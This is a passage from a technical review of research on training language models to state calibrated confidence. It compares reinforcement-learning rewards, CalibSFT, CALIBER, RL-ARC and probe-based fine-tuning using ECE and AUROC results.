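*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward, in a different notation, on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence in every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model must have learned to separate some right answers from wrong ones.

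Guo and colleagues argue that training sharpens a confidence signal the model already had. They found that its internal representations changed little, while the last layers produced high confidence numbers more selectively. This fits the finding that hidden states hold more information than the stated number, but it doesn't show that both results involve the same signal.

### Why a model may never try a lower number

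The calibration reward doesn't always work. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a Damani-style reward, using several set-ups. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They had tuned these runs only lightly, so more tuning might have helped.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. They examined the "confidence prior", the confidences that three models stated before any such training. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers also came with high confidence.

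A value that the model rarely states also changes slowly. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of stating value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The update to the model's score $\eta_i$ for that value is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on a type of question, and states 95% confidence in 98 of 100 responses and 30% in the other two. The push towards stating 30% is $0.02\times0.41=0.008$. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be $0.5\times0.21=0.106$, about 13 times as strong.

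Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They also report that AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, didn't improve during training. On their eight mathematics benchmarks, however, it rose from 0.719 to 0.824, so the model learned to rank its answers better even though its stated confidence stayed within a narrow range.

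Their remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range of stated confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response gets a new confidence halfway between the share of right answers to that question and its own grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, right answers get 0.7 and wrong ones get 0.2, so the average is 0.4. The researchers fine-tune the model on equal numbers of responses at each confidence level. The model learns confidence from all of these responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

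| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Damani's reward alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then Damani's reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone made confidence on new tasks less inflated but worse at ranking answers. Reinforcement learning reversed that loss. Starting from CalibSFT also improved ECE and AUROC for the four other reward schemes tested, on both mathematics and new tasks. The AUROC gains on new tasks were small (0.008 to 0.046), while ECE fell by 0.05 to 0.31.

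### One number before reasoning and one after

*CALIBER*, from June 2026, trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The rewards for both numbers penalize squared error. Confidence before reasoning is compared with the share of sampled responses to the question that were correct, and confidence after reasoning is compared with whether that particular response was correct. A separate reward for correctness keeps the model trying to answer correctly.

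After the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, its second number had an ECE of 0.028 on new problems of the same kind, compared with 0.092 under Damani's reward. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the ECEs were almost equal, at 0.022 and 0.029. The researchers used these same problems to choose the best checkpoint of each run, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely than it did under Damani's reward, but was hardly any better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On trivia, ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.082, while AUROC went from 0.814 to 0.809. The larger model's confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers better on trivia and GPQA Diamond.

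To test whether it matters which number is paired with which target, the researchers swapped the two targets. On unfamiliar questions, the swapped version had a higher ECE in all six comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.23. The version with the original targets had a higher AUROC in only four of the six. The swap wasn't the only difference between the runs, because only the swapped run rewarded correctness during its first phase.

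On unfamiliar questions, reasoning changed the smaller model's confidence only slightly. Its second number was on average 5.0 percentage points higher than its first when its answer was right and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong, so most of the final number was in place before the trace. The model may also have anchored on the first number, which was still in its context when it wrote the second.

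*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026) proposes that the model also rate its reasoning. After answering, the model states its confidence $q$ in the answer and a separate confidence $r$ that its reasoning was sound. The reward is Damani's minus a further penalty of $0.4\,(q-r)^2$ for a right answer or $0.15\,r^2$ for a wrong one. This is meant to make the model state high confidence only if it also trusts its reasoning.

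The extra penalty moves the peak of the reward away from the honest number. For any $q$, the model can choose the $r$ that costs least. With $a=0.4p$ and $b=0.15(1-p)$, the best answer confidence is then

$$q=\frac{p}{1+\frac{ab}{a+b}}$$

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the model maximises its expected reward by stating 57% confidence. This slight underconfidence helps on new tasks where models are usually overconfident.

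On new tasks, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.20 with Damani's reward and 0.16 with this one, and an AUROC of 0.54 with both. Its average confidence, estimated as before, fell from about 66% to 63%, so the built-in caution may explain most of the drop in ECE. Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69.

In a control experiment, Lee and Lee found that Qwen2.5-7B's calibration depended little on which answers got higher confidence. When they shuffled the stated confidences at random among the answers, expected calibration error (ECE) on new tasks rose only from 0.16 to 0.19. The Brier score before shuffling was 0.26, worse than the 0.25 a model gets by always stating 50%.

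### Teaching a model to state its probe's score

Xi and colleagues avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Their probe gave better-calibrated estimates than the model's own stated confidence, but it needs access to hidden states. They therefore used it to write training examples:

1. Qwen3-14B answers each training question 20 times, and the probe scores every trace.
2. The researchers replace the confidence that the model stated, both inside the trace and at the end, with the probe's score.
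3. Another language model rejects traces whose wording no longer fits the number, such as "definitely true" next to 35.
4. They fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining traces.

The resulting model states its confidence in ordinary text and no longer needs the probe. On trivia, ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 and AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.928. On three other sets of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Fine-tuning without replacing the numbers left ECE on those three sets at 0.522, so the gain came from the new numbers.

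Training the model on a more obvious label, the share of its 20 answers that were right, gave an ECE of 0.227 on the other factual sets, even though that share measures accuracy on the training questions more precisely than the probe does. Most of the difference between this result and that of training on the probe's scores came from questions that the model almost never answers correctly. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they reflect what the model's hidden states already encode. The model could only memorise the remaining variation in accuracy question by question, which doesn't help with new questions.

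ConfTuner, an existing method that trains only the final number with a Brier-type loss, also got good results without the probe. On the same three sets, it reached an ECE of 0.125 and a higher AUROC, 0.815. But its final number can contradict the trace. In 28% of cases where the trace also contained a confidence, the two differed by more than 20 points.

### What carries over to new tasks?

The table shows stated confidence before and after each kind of training, on tasks outside the training data. The *CALIBER* figures are averages over its three sets of unfamiliar questions. The studies used different tasks, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

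| Training | Model | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, on HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40, 0.21 | 0.54, 0.68 |
| Damani and colleagues, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45, 0.25 | 0.53, 0.60 |
| *CALIBER* | 7 billion parameters | 0.47, 0.16 | 0.65, 0.69 |
| *CALIBER* | 30 billion parameters | 0.48, 0.18 | 0.60, 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT and Damani's reward | Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 0.18 | 0.66, 0.71 |
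| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49, 0.16 | 0.53, 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 0.34, 0.17 | 0.65, 0.69 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 0.54, 0.11 | 0.72, 0.78 |
| Xi and colleagues | Ministral-3-8B | 0.63, 0.14 | 0.64, 0.78 |

ECE falls by at least 44% in every row, while the gain in AUROC ranges from 0.01 to 0.15. The lower ECE is useful because a trained model no longer states 95% confidence for nearly everything. But the remaining error is large, and it grows when the new task is much harder than the training task. On SimpleQA, where both *CALIBER* models got about 5% of answers right, ECE was 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger.

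Ranking improved in several models, and some of the gains carried over to quite different subjects. Xi's model learned to state its confidence from trivia alone, but its AUROC on MATH-500 mathematics problems was 0.872, compared with 0.718 for a model fine-tuned the same way on the original confidence numbers.

The training seems to transfer mainly an ability to tell which questions the model can answer. When Xi and colleagues used the average of the probe's scores for a question as the label for all its traces, ECE on the other factual sets fell further, to 0.099, and AUROC stayed about the same. This kind of training doesn't help with the confident misconceptions that the probe also misses, and the newly trained models' average confidence on those questions was still at least 0.65.
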